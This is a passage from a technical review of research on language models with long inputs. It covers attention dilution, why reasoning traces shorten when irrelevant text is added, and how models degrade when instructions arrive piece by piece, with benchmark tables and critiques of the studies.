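Now suppose that m of the other tokens are distractors with scores no more than D below the target's. Each of these adds at least e^(z* − D) to the bottom of the fraction, which is the same as e^(z*) × e^(−D). The bottom is therefore at least e^(z*) × (1 + m e^(−D)). Dividing through by e^(z*) gives

weight on the target ≤ 1 / (1 + m e^(−D)).

With D = 5, a distractor at the edge of that range receives 1/148 as much weight as the target. But a thousand of them together receive 6.7 times the target's weight, which leaves the target with at most 13% of the total. With ten thousand, it gets at most 1.5%. A model can therefore hardly use the target even when it has the highest score of any token in the input.

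To prevent this, the gap between the target's score and the other tokens' scores has to grow with the input. In the worst case, all T − 1 other tokens score exactly D below the target. The target then keeps at least half the weight only if (T − 1) × e^(−D) is at most 1, so D must be at least ln(T − 1). That minimum is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000, 11.5 for 100,000 and 13.8 for a million, rising by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in length.

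This growth is slow, but standard attention doesn't provide it automatically, because the parts of the model that compute scores stay the same after training, whatever the length of the input. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained small models with a learnable score multiplier for each context size. The multiplier grew with the logarithm of the size, as this argument predicts.

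### Evidence that dilution happens

A model's attention to the relevant text can weaken as its input grows. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query. With 500 documents in context, the right one supplied 91% of the output of a key attention layer. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it supplied 1%, and the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

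With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 18.8%. Training a version that multiplied scores by the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to about 17%. This is good evidence that dilution caused part of the loss, though the heads were also getting worse at ranking. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for this test, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range, so the decline isn't limited to tiny models.

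The bound depends on the number of close competitors, and most tokens in ordinary text may not be among them. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among different kinds of filler. With unrelated filler, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 stayed at 96% accuracy or better up to 32,000 tokens. With filler made of similar statements about other nouns, some of which gave the river a different code, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Across five small models and more than 126,000 trials, attention on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance the models lost, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

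The first of these results is stronger than the second. Nearly all the damage came from statements that gave the river another code, and nothing in the text marked one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Statements that only shared the format did little harm, although Liu could test them separately only on short inputs. In contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

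Dilution by similar tokens also can't easily explain every loss. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of blank space, which looks nothing like an exam question, cut the same model's score on a standard exam from 59.1% to 36.0%. Ordinary filler of that length lowered it by less than two points. Du and colleagues had earlier found similar harm from blank space.

### What the bound means for a reasoning trace

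Bansal and colleagues extend the argument to the tokens a model writes while thinking. The target's share of what attention passes to each new token is at most the attention weight on the target. If that weight is 1.5% for every token in a trace, then at most 1.5% of what attention passes to each token comes from the target, and the model doesn't get a more concentrated version of the target's content by reading the trace when it answers.

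The paper says thinking tokens can't help much "unless some intermediate token first assigns non-trivial attention to the needle", meaning the target. One such token is enough to escape the bound, because the model can then write the fact into its trace. The proof also covers only a single attention layer. A real model has dozens of layers and many heads, so a few heads that attend strongly to the target may be enough even when the average head gives it very little attention.

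The paper's summary claims more than its proof supports. According to the summary, a successful method must change how well the query matches the text, and generating more tokens with the same weights won't do this. But the model computes each query from everything written so far, so every new line of a trace produces a new query with the same weights. For example, after the model writes "Seoul, 86; Beijing, 82", the new query is for the record that follows Beijing.

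A better query can greatly increase the target's share of attention. In the earlier example with 10,000 distractors, the target got at most 1.5% of the attention when its score led by 5. If a new query raised that lead to 10 over every distractor, the limit would rise to 69%. Whether a trace can produce such a query depends on the task and can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

### Finding a bug and checking a log

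Bansal and colleagues tested their argument on two artificial tasks. In the first, they put a one-line bug into the code of OLMo, an open language model. The model being tested had to name the faulty line, given a description of the bug's symptoms and up to 10,000 lines of code. In the second, the model read a log of 25 to 500 bank transactions and had to find the one with an error and identify the error, such as an arithmetic mistake or an overdrawn account.

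The team tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Thinking helped on short inputs, but its advantage shrank as the inputs got longer, until the models scored about the same with thinking on or off. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with thinking on. The last column is the share of attention on the target, averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task | Input tokens | Accuracy | Attention on target |
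|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 512 | 50.0% | 0.64 |
| Code bug | 2,050 | 21.6% | 0.38 |
| Code bug | 7,450 | 17.2% | 0.26 |
| Code bug | 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Transaction log | 512 | 36.0% | 0.46 |
| Transaction log | 2,536 | 6.0% | 0.22 |
| Transaction log | 5,120 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| Transaction log | 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.04 |

Attention and accuracy fell together, as expected if attention is diluted. At the longer lengths, both were higher when the researchers used test-time training, which meant briefly training the model on the input before it answered.

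The attention figures are weaker evidence about thinking than they look, because the team seems to have measured attention while the model was writing its answer. In the counting experiments, a thinking model could lose the original records at that point and remain just as accurate, because it was reading from its trace. A model may therefore pay little attention to the target while answering even if it found the target earlier in its trace. Showing that no step reached the evidence would require measuring attention throughout the trace.

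Apart from dilution, the log task also gets harder because every added transaction is another one to check. A model that had to judge all 500 correctly, with a 1% error rate on each, would succeed less than 1% of the time. This is the same (1 − g)^N problem, with a much larger N. If the model stopped at the first transaction it judged to be wrong, it would succeed about 20% of the time. The trace limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens may have added to the difficulty, since the longest logs were longer than that.

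### Do the two accounts conflict?

Qwen3-4B appears in both studies. With thinking on, it averaged 94.4% on the counting task, which used passages of up to 20,000 tokens, but it scored 1% on transaction logs half that long. The same model did far worse on shorter input, so the tasks must differ in how easy it is to retrieve each piece of information.

In the counting task, the target is easy to describe and looks unlike its surroundings. A sentence about a city score audit stands out in an essay about startups, so there are few close distractors apart from the other records, and the model goes through those one by one in its trace. In the log, every line looks much like the faulty one. The model also has no words to search for, because a transaction is wrong only in relation to the balances before it. The code task is in between, since the prompt describes the symptoms, and the model kept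 20% of its short-input accuracy there, compared with 3% on the logs.

*HeadMem* (2026) also supports the idea that the right words matter. It describes a method for compressing a long input into a memory of 2,048 tokens, using the heads that retrieve information. These heads mostly respond to words that appear in the question. In a chain of five linked statements about variables, they found the first, which contained the value in the question, but missed later ones. When the researchers put all five statements into the memory, the models could connect them well enough that scores on inputs of 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8 for a Llama model and from 23.0 to 92.2 for Qwen2.5.

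A reasoning trace could fill this gap. If the first statement is "X2 equals X1", writing it down puts "X2" into the recent text, where the attention heads can use it to find the next statement. This would explain why thinking helps with chains of facts that the model can't retrieve from the question alone.

A model can still fail when it knows exactly which word to look up. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of links between nodes and asked for the route from one node to another. Each node on the route had only one link leading out of it, so after every step the model had the exact name to look up. Accuracy on individual steps fell from over 90% on short lists to about 20% at 32,000 tokens. Each route had four steps, so at that accuracy almost no route would be entirely right, and the model scored 1% on whole routes.

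At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the attention it received had dropped sharply. Ye and colleagues then increased the weight of the tokens these heads picked out, without retraining the model.

| Model | Method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Normal | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Extra weight | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |
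| Qwen3-32B | Normal | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B | Extra weight | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

The extra weight helped the larger model most at 16,000 tokens and above, but it recovered only part of the loss. Even when the right link is in the top 5% of a very long list, many others can rank ahead of it, so some of the remaining failures are probably ranking errors.

Thinking was off in this test, though the model still wrote out the route. With thinking on and inputs of 128,000 tokens, the same change improved Qwen3-8B by 3.5 points on MRCR and 6.7 points on LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. These gains suggest that thinking alone had not fully repaired the model's attention.

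The two accounts are therefore complementary. The counting account explains what a model gains by dividing a task into separate fetches, and dilution plausibly explains why each fetch becomes less reliable as similar text accumulates. The link between dilution and reliability is still partly conjecture. Shan and colleagues tried a curve based on the dilution formula, with the number of distractors growing in proportion to length, and it fitted their data only about as well as a straight line.

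### Larger models

Thinking does not always fail on long inputs, even for the models that Bansal and colleagues tested. They also ran the models on LongBench-v2, with thinking traces of up to about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4 | 26.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 42.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6 | 54.2 | 14.6 |

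The averages for Qwen3-32B are simple means of its scores on the benchmark's six categories. The questions have four options, so the smallest model scored close to chance both with and without thinking. The benefit of thinking grew steadily with model size, but thinking lowered some individual scores. On questions about code, it reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 26 to 18, while it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 36 to 61.

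Nearly all the evidence about mechanisms comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and frontier models can do far better on similar tasks. Qwen3-8B could hardly follow four links in a list of 32,000 tokens, while Claude Mythos 5 did well on the harder GraphWalks test at a million tokens. The dilution bound applies to any model with standard attention, but it doesn't determine how large a lead the target has. A model whose queries gave the right text a lead of 14 over everything else could keep about half its attention there even at a million tokens. None of these studies measured attention inside a frontier model, so it is unknown whether such models do better through sharper attention, better-aimed traces or some other change in their design.

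## Do models think less when the context is already long?

Reasoning models usually write shorter traces for a problem when the context already contains other text, even text they identify as irrelevant. They mostly cut the checking after they reach an answer, and their accuracy tends to fall too. The shorter traces seem to explain only part of that fall, because even when researchers restore much of the missing length, the models still do worse than they do without the other text.

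Most of the evidence comes from Rodionov and colleagues, who used self-contained problems that don't require the model to look anything up in the surrounding text. This separates the effect of context on thinking from the retrieval failures seen in counting and log-checking tasks.

### One problem in four settings

The team gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings:

- Alone: the prompt contains one problem.
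- Paired: the prompt contains two unrelated problems, and the model must solve both.
- Long text: 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled "old data", come before the problem.
- Second turn: the model solves one problem, and the user then asks an unrelated one. Each message is complete, unlike in tests with sharded instructions.

The problems were 400 olympiad questions from IMOAnswerBench and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, so they almost never reached the limit. The table gives accuracy in percent. Brackets in the "Alone" column show the average number of reasoning tokens per problem, and brackets in the other three columns show the change from that number.

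| Test | Model | Alone | Paired | Long text | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28,771) | 62.4 (−30%) | 67.8 (−43%) | 67.0 (−40%) |
| Olympiad | Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9,240) | 52.8 (−39%) | 67.0 (−32%) | 71.0 (−19%) |
| Olympiad | gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 (24,180) | 64.0 (−28%) | 64.0 (−51%) | 69.3 (−18%) |
| Olympiad | Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 (23,090) | 67.0 (−41%) | 80.3 (−14%) | 82.5 (−6%) |
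| Olympiad | Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 (29,615) | 65.0 (−34%) | 70.8 (−21%) | 72.8 (+3%) |
| Science | Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 (12,364) | 83.6 (−41%) | 82.1 (−44%) | 83.8 (−62%) |
| Science | Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 (3,638) | 79.8 (−39%) | 82.6 (−44%) | 78.5 (−63%) |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 (10,762) | 64.0 (−31%) | 57.6 (−66%) | 72.5 (−58%) |
| Science | Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 (12,927) | 89.4 (−39%) | 89.6 (−16%) | 88.7 (−74%) |
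| Science | Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 (11,121) | 70.7 (−31%) | 78.0 (−31%) | 73.2 (−58%) |

Reasoning traces were shorter in 29 of the 30 comparisons with giving the model the problem alone. Accuracy also fell in 29, though some of the drops are too small to mean much. The largest drop was 20.7 points, for gpt-oss-120b on science questions after the long text, where its traces shrank from 10,762 tokens to 3,711. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 16% fewer reasoning tokens in the same setting, and its score stayed at 89.6. Gemini also had the largest reduction in trace length, 74%, on science questions in the second turn, but its score fell by only 0.9 points.

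On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, adding just a few hundred tokens of text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and longer additions cut them by half. The subject of the text hardly mattered. gpt-oss-120b averaged 11,055 tokens and scored 63.5 when the added text was proofs of olympiad lemmas, compared with 11,876 tokens and 64.0 when it was Shakespeare's plays.

The models didn't seem confused about what to do. The team read Qwen3-32B's traces and found only a few passing remarks that the play was unrelated to the problem.

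Traces also shrank on programming problems, but accuracy fell less. After a long text, Qwen3.5-27B's traces were 24% shorter and its score fell from 87 to 85. In the second turn, the traces were 73% shorter and the score was 81.

### Less checking

With the long text added, the models used almost as many tokens to reach a first candidate answer but stopped sooner after it. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B first stated an answer after 797 tokens with the problem alone and after 698 with the long text. The rest of its trace shrank from 2,624 tokens to 1,677. The drop after the first answer accounts for 91% of the total reduction in Qwen3-32B and about 97% in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

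Cutting repeated checks is often harmless, since a model that has already solved an easy problem gains little from them, but on harder problems the first answer is more likely to be wrong. In 50 runs of Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b on each of 30 olympiad problems, the losses from the long text were mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Added text shortens thinking more than it shortens ordinary responses, at least in Qwen3.5-27B. On MATH-500, the added text cut the model's reasoning traces by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With thinking off, its visible responses shrank by 19%, from 1,664 tokens to 1,348. The model still wrote far more with thinking on, but the gap between the two modes shrank by more than half.

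Rodionov and colleagues don't report accuracy for that comparison, but they do for Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with separately trained instruct and thinking versions. They tested it on the same problems, with about 32,000 tokens of added text or earlier conversation. Brackets here show the average number of tokens the model wrote.

| Olmo 3 version | Alone | Long text | Later turn |
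|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 91.2 (925) | 89.8 (1,162) | 90.5 (1,089) |
| Thinking | 95.2 (3,664) | 93.2 (2,859) | 92.2 (2,788) |

The thinking version scored higher in every condition but degraded more by all three measures. After the long text, it lost 2.0 points while the other version lost 1.4, its retention was slightly lower, and its errors grew by a factor of 1.42 compared with 1.16. The gap was wider in conversation, where the thinking version lost 3.0 points and the other lost 0.7. These differences are small (one point is five problems), and the two versions were trained differently, so this is weak evidence that thinking itself adds to the degradation.

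Traces can shorten without reinforcement learning. An earlier Olmo checkpoint, which had only learned to imitate worked reasoning, wrote traces 29% shorter after the long text.

### Why the trace ends early

A trace could end early because the reasoning went differently, or because the surrounding text makes the model more likely to stop. To separate these explanations, the researchers took nearly finished traces that Qwen3-32B had written in the crowded settings and removed the last 64 tokens of each. They then had the model write 64 new tokens with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt.

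| In the 64 new tokens | No added text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ends | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Contains "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Contains "Alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Contains "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |

The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference. In one example, the model had just found that 196 has nine divisors. It checked again when there was no added text, but went straight to the final answer when there were 16,000 tokens of it.

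The result is less uniform in other models. For traces that Qwen3.5-27B had written after the long text, putting that text back raised the share that ended from 3.1% to 11.0%. For Gemma 4 31B, the share was 16.1% with or without the text, although an earlier conversation raised it to 32.9%. Gemma's traces still get shorter after a long text, so the last 64 tokens can't be the whole explanation.

Added text also makes a model more confident in the same work. The researchers interrupted Qwen3-32B near the end of its traces and had it rate its confidence in its partial solution on a ten-step scale. When rating traces it had written after the long text, it chose the top rating, "Almost certain", 41.2% of the time with no added text and 85.4% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The partial solutions were the same, so the extra confidence had no basis. The effect was much smaller when the researchers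 asked for a number from 0 to 99. The model then gave the top score 82.1% of the time with no added text and 90.2% with it. Overconfidence would explain why the model stops checking, but the researchers did not test whether changing its confidence changes when it stops.

### Crowded prompts in other studies

Other researchers have also found that models think less per problem when a prompt contains several. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 up to 15 questions at once. Reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question to 710, and phrases such as "wait" nearly disappeared. Average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. Many of the tasks were easy. The team also counted a question as wrong if the model ran out of tokens, which happened more often when the model had only one question and overthought it.

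Accuracy falls sharply on hard problems when a prompt contains several questions. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 96% on grade-school mathematics with 3 to 12 questions per prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult US competition, it fell from 81.7% to 52.5% with 2 to 5 questions per prompt.

Thinking less about each problem was not clearly the cause, though. Two small models both scored 83.4% on MATH-500 when given one problem at a time. When given several at once, the one whose training had limited its reasoning length averaged 73.2%, and the other averaged 42.5%. Pan and colleagues found that weaker models often spent too many tokens on the first question, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes skipped questions. Something similar may have happened in the Shakespeare study when models were given two problems together. gpt-oss-120b solved 51% of the programming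 problems that came first and 86% of those that came second, compared with 89% when each problem was given alone. A general reduction in thinking wouldn't produce such a large gap between the first and second problems.

Conversation can shorten visible reasoning as well. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset, either alone or at the end of a chat with a booking assistant. The models gave shorter and less accurate answers in the chat, even with no instruction to be brief. They often answered first and justified the answer afterwards. Telling them to take more time when a question needed reasoning helped some models but didn't make their responses longer.

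### How much of the loss comes from thinking less?

After the long text, the five models rank in the same order by how much their olympiad traces shortened and by how much accuracy they lost, from gpt-oss-120b (51% shorter, 9.8 points lost) to Gemini 3 Flash (14% shorter, 2.5 points lost). This is only weak evidence that shorter traces cause lower scores, because five models are few and a model more affected by irrelevant text might both stop sooner and reason worse. In the second turn, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly longer traces and still lost two points.

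Making the models think longer is a better test. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the olympiad traces written after the long text. They then let the model continue with the Shakespeare plays either still in the prompt or removed. Brackets show the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | Long text | Extra check, text kept | Extra check, text removed | Problem alone |
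|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 (6,252) | 68.3 (8,058) | 71.8 (10,301) | 72.7 (9,240) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 (16,415) | 68.5 (18,191) | 69.3 (19,865) | 74.5 (28,771) |

With the plays left in the prompt, Gemma regained 60% of its missing trace length but only 23% of its lost accuracy. Removing them restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the plays made the checks less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen's result is harder to interpret because its traces stayed far below their normal length. The same extra check might also have raised scores on clean prompts, but the team gives no results for that.

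Forcing a model to check its work may also be less useful than the thinking it would have done on its own. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), repeatedly adding "Wait" raised the average trace from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 while accuracy steadily fell. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes changed nothing.

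Raising the limit on thinking doesn't settle the question either, because a model may not use the extra tokens. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of text search, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. Yen and colleagues raised the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Scores on state tracking and pattern learning sometimes improved as the limit rose to 16,000, then leveled off. A cleaner experiment would require the same minimum amount of thinking on long and short inputs and compare the results.

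Prompting models to think more had mixed results. Rodionov and colleagues tried several prompts and reported the best, which demanded "absolute maximum" effort. It barely changed how much the long text shortened traces. gpt-oss-120b's traces were still 51% shorter than with the problem alone. The accuracy drop from the long text shrank from 6.7 points to 3.9 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5.7 to 2.9 for Gemma, but grew from 9.8 to 12.1 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's traces after the long text were slightly shorter with this prompt than without it, so longer thinking can't explain its improvement.

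The strongest evidence that shorter traces explain only part of the accuracy drop comes from fine-tuning. The team trained the early Olmo checkpoint further on worked solutions, many with irrelevant text or conversation before the problem. After a 32,000-token text, the new model's traces were 98% as long as with the problem alone, up from 71% before the training, but the accuracy drop shrank only from 3.1 points to 2.3. After 32,000 tokens of conversation, trace length recovered from 60% to 91%, but the accuracy drop grew from 5.4 points to 6.3. If shorter traces were the whole cause, both drops should have nearly vanished. However, the differences amount to only a few problems, too few to estimate precisely how much of the drop shorter traces cause.

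Some of the remaining loss may come from length itself. Du and colleagues found that scores fell even when they masked the irrelevant tokens so the model couldn't attend to them. Liu objects that masking leaves a long gap in the positions of the visible tokens, which doesn't occur in training. In retrieval tests at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% with neutral filler visible and 48% to 54% with the same filler masked. The masking result therefore probably overstates how much ordinary irrelevant text lowers scores. It is still unclear how much of the loss on hard problems such text would cause if the model checked its work as carefully as usual.

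## Do reasoning models hold up when instructions arrive in pieces?

Reasoning models lose about as much performance as other models when a user reveals an instruction piece by piece. In the original test by Laban and Hayashi, the two reasoning models kept 64% and 61% of their single-message scores, and the other thirteen models kept 61% on average. Newer models seem to lose somewhat less, but their losses are still large. Because these results come from comparing different models, they are better evidence of how reasoning models perform than of what reasoning itself contributes.

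### How the sharded test works

Laban and Hayashi published the test at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their paper won a best paper award there, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that each contain a single fact. The snowball problem becomes five pieces, one of which contains only the fact that Jay is preparing for a fight with his sister. A language model drafted the pieces, and two of the researchers reviewed every set.

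Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, reworded to fit the conversation. If the model being tested asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can reply with the piece that answers the question. The tested model isn't told that the information will come gradually. GPT-4o-mini also sorts each of the tested model's replies into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question or an answer attempt, and the software scores every attempt. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

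A conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has no pieces left, and the model's best attempt determines the score. A model can therefore try the snowball problem up to five times in SHARDED, but only once in FULL or CONCAT. It can also get credit for a lucky guess before it has all the facts. This scoring makes the measured losses smaller than they would be if only the last answer counted.

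There are six tasks:

- Code: write a Python function.
- Database: write a query in SQL, a database language, for example to find stores that carry more products than average.
- Actions: write the commands for a request such as playing 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5.
- Math: solve a grade-school word problem.
- Data-to-text: write a caption for a table.
- Summary: summarize about 20 documents and cite them.

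The first four tasks are pass/fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. Captions and summaries get partial credit. The team prepared 90 to 120 instructions per task and ran each of 15 models ten times on every instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

CONCAT scores came close to FULL scores partly because the team discarded any instruction whose list version scored below 80% of the original in trial runs. This is reasonable for a control because the remaining instructions still work after rewording, so any further loss in SHARDED must come from the conversation.

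### Aptitude and unreliability

Repeating each instruction ten times shows whether a model has become worse at a task or just less consistent. If S1 to S10 are its scores on one instruction, then

average performance P = (S1 + S2 + … + S10) / 10

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

The team then averages each measure over all instructions. In an example from the paper, a model gets ten complete instructions, solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth. Its average performance and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. In conversation, its average falls to 60. The model may now solve only six of the instructions, but every time, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it may still be able to solve all nine, but manage each in only six or seven runs out of ten. Its aptitude is then still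 90, but its unreliability rises to 90.

The real losses look more like the second case. Average performance fell by 39%, but aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED, the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. One different word early on can change the rest of the conversation, and reducing randomness didn't help much. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points in SHARDED, compared with 3 in FULL.

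The 16% figure is less reassuring than it seems, though, because aptitude on a pass/fail task falls only once success becomes rare. A model that solves an instruction in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on it, the same as a model that solves it every time.

### Results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1

The table shows o3's scores on each task and the share of its FULL score that each model kept. The last column is the mean for the other thirteen models (eleven for Summary, because two had context windows too small for the documents).

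| Task | o3, FULL | o3, SHARDED | o3 retention | DeepSeek-R1 retention | Other models' retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 86.4 | 53.0 | 61% | 71% | 72% |
| Database | 92.0 | 35.4 | 38% | 34% | 41% |
| Actions | 89.8 | 60.2 | 67% | 49% | 55% |
| Data-to-text | 40.2 | 21.7 | 54% | 74% | 71% |
| Math | 81.6 | 63.1 | 77% | 70% | 68% |
| Summary | 30.7 | 26.5 | 86% | 66% | 57% |

Averaged over the tasks, retention was 64.1% for o3, 60.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and a mean of 60.8% for the other models. This ranks o3 sixth of the fifteen models and DeepSeek-R1 tenth. Both also became about as unreliable as the rest. Unreliability rose from 21 to 50 points for o3, from 15 to 51 for DeepSeek-R1, and from an average of 24 to 50 for the other models.

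Both reasoning models did relatively well on Math and Summary, but neither result is good evidence that reasoning helps. On Summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout also kept between 80% and 90% of their scores. On Math, o3's score of 81.6 on complete grade-school problems is suspiciously low. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini got 88.1, so o3 probably lost points for something other than its arithmetic, such as the format of its answers. If o3 had scored 95 on the complete problems and the same 63.1 in conversation, it would have kept 66% of its score, slightly below the average for the other models.

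The results on the four pass/fail tasks are less favorable to the reasoning models. These results are averages of the published scores for seven of the stronger models.

| Model | Thinking | FULL | SHARDED | Absolute drop | Retention | Errors grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 96.0 | 54.3 | 41.7 | 57% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | 95.7 | 53.1 | 42.6 | 56% | 10.8 |
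| GPT-4.1 | No | 94.0 | 63.1 | 30.9 | 67% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not stated | 93.1 | 57.1 | 36.0 | 61% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | No | 93.0 | 59.1 | 33.9 | 64% | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | 88.2 | 51.0 | 37.2 | 58% | 4.1 |
| o3 | Yes | 87.4 | 52.9 | 34.5 | 61% | 3.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of all fifteen models on complete instructions, but in conversation it scored below GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which don't write a reasoning trace. It degraded more than either of them by all three measures. o3 lost slightly more points than GPT-4o and kept a slightly smaller share of its score. o3's errors grew by the smallest factor in the table, but only because it made more errors to begin with. GPT-4.1 would have been the best choice among these models for this kind of conversation.

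### Does extra test-time compute really not help?

Laban and Hayashi's conclusion that extra test-time compute doesn't help on its own goes further than their data, which show only that reasoning models lost performance in conversation too. The team labeled only two models as reasoning models and ran neither with thinking off. It also didn't test DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. If V3 loses even more than R1 does, thinking may have helped R1 considerably.

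The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also doubtful. Laban and Hayashi counted Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as non-reasoning models, although both can reason before answering, and didn't report whether either did so in the test. They used default settings and limited the Gemini models' replies to 1,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

Moving the two Gemini models to the reasoning group changes the averages slightly. Average retention is then 63.8% for the four reasoning models and 60.0% for the other eleven. But those eleven include several small models, and the three strongest (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) average 61.9%. These differences of two to four points are too small to mean much, given that retention among the eleven ranges from 50.5% to 66.1%.

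### Do longer replies explain the result?

Laban and Hayashi blame the reasoning models' longer replies, and they have some direct evidence that long replies go with worse results. For each model and instruction, they sorted the ten conversations by average reply length. The shortest fifth scored 40.7 on average and the longest fifth 35.6. On Database, the scores were 43.8 and 31.3. On Actions, the pattern reversed, with 41.5 for the shortest fifth and 50.8 for the longest.

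This is a better comparison than o3 against GPT-4o, because the model and the instruction stay the same. But the effect is small. Scores differ by 5 points between the shortest and longest replies, while o3 lost 27 points between FULL and SHARDED and DeepSeek-R1 lost 30. A model may also write longer replies because the conversation has already gone wrong. Long replies could cancel out a modest benefit from thinking, but they are unlikely to account for most of the loss.

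The timing of the first answer seems to matter more. On Code and Math, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. o3 scored 21.0 and 68.0, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.5 and 50.2, with a peak of 66.4 when its first attempt came in the fourth fifth. Some of this may reflect differences between problems, since a model may be more likely to wait on some kinds than on others. On Database and Actions, models usually attempted an answer at the first turn, so the same comparison wasn't possible.

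Later answers also tend to keep material from earlier ones. Correct programs from SHARDED conversations were 27% longer than those from FULL conversations, which suggests that models keep patching an old draft instead of starting again. In the Summary task, models cited documents from the middle of the conversation less often. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% to those from the second or third.

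### What thinking could and could not do

A reasoning trace can't supply a fact that the user hasn't given yet. At the first turn of the snowball problem, a model should recognize that it doesn't know Jay's speed or his target, and then ask or wait. Reinforcement learning on complete problems rewards right answers but probably does little to teach a model to wait, because those problems already include all the information it needs. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Found in Conversation* (2026) both report that training on sharded conversations helps, so at least part of the problem seems to be learned behavior.

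Warning the model that instructions may arrive in pieces doesn't seem to be enough. When Laban and Hayashi told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average on the pass/fail tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

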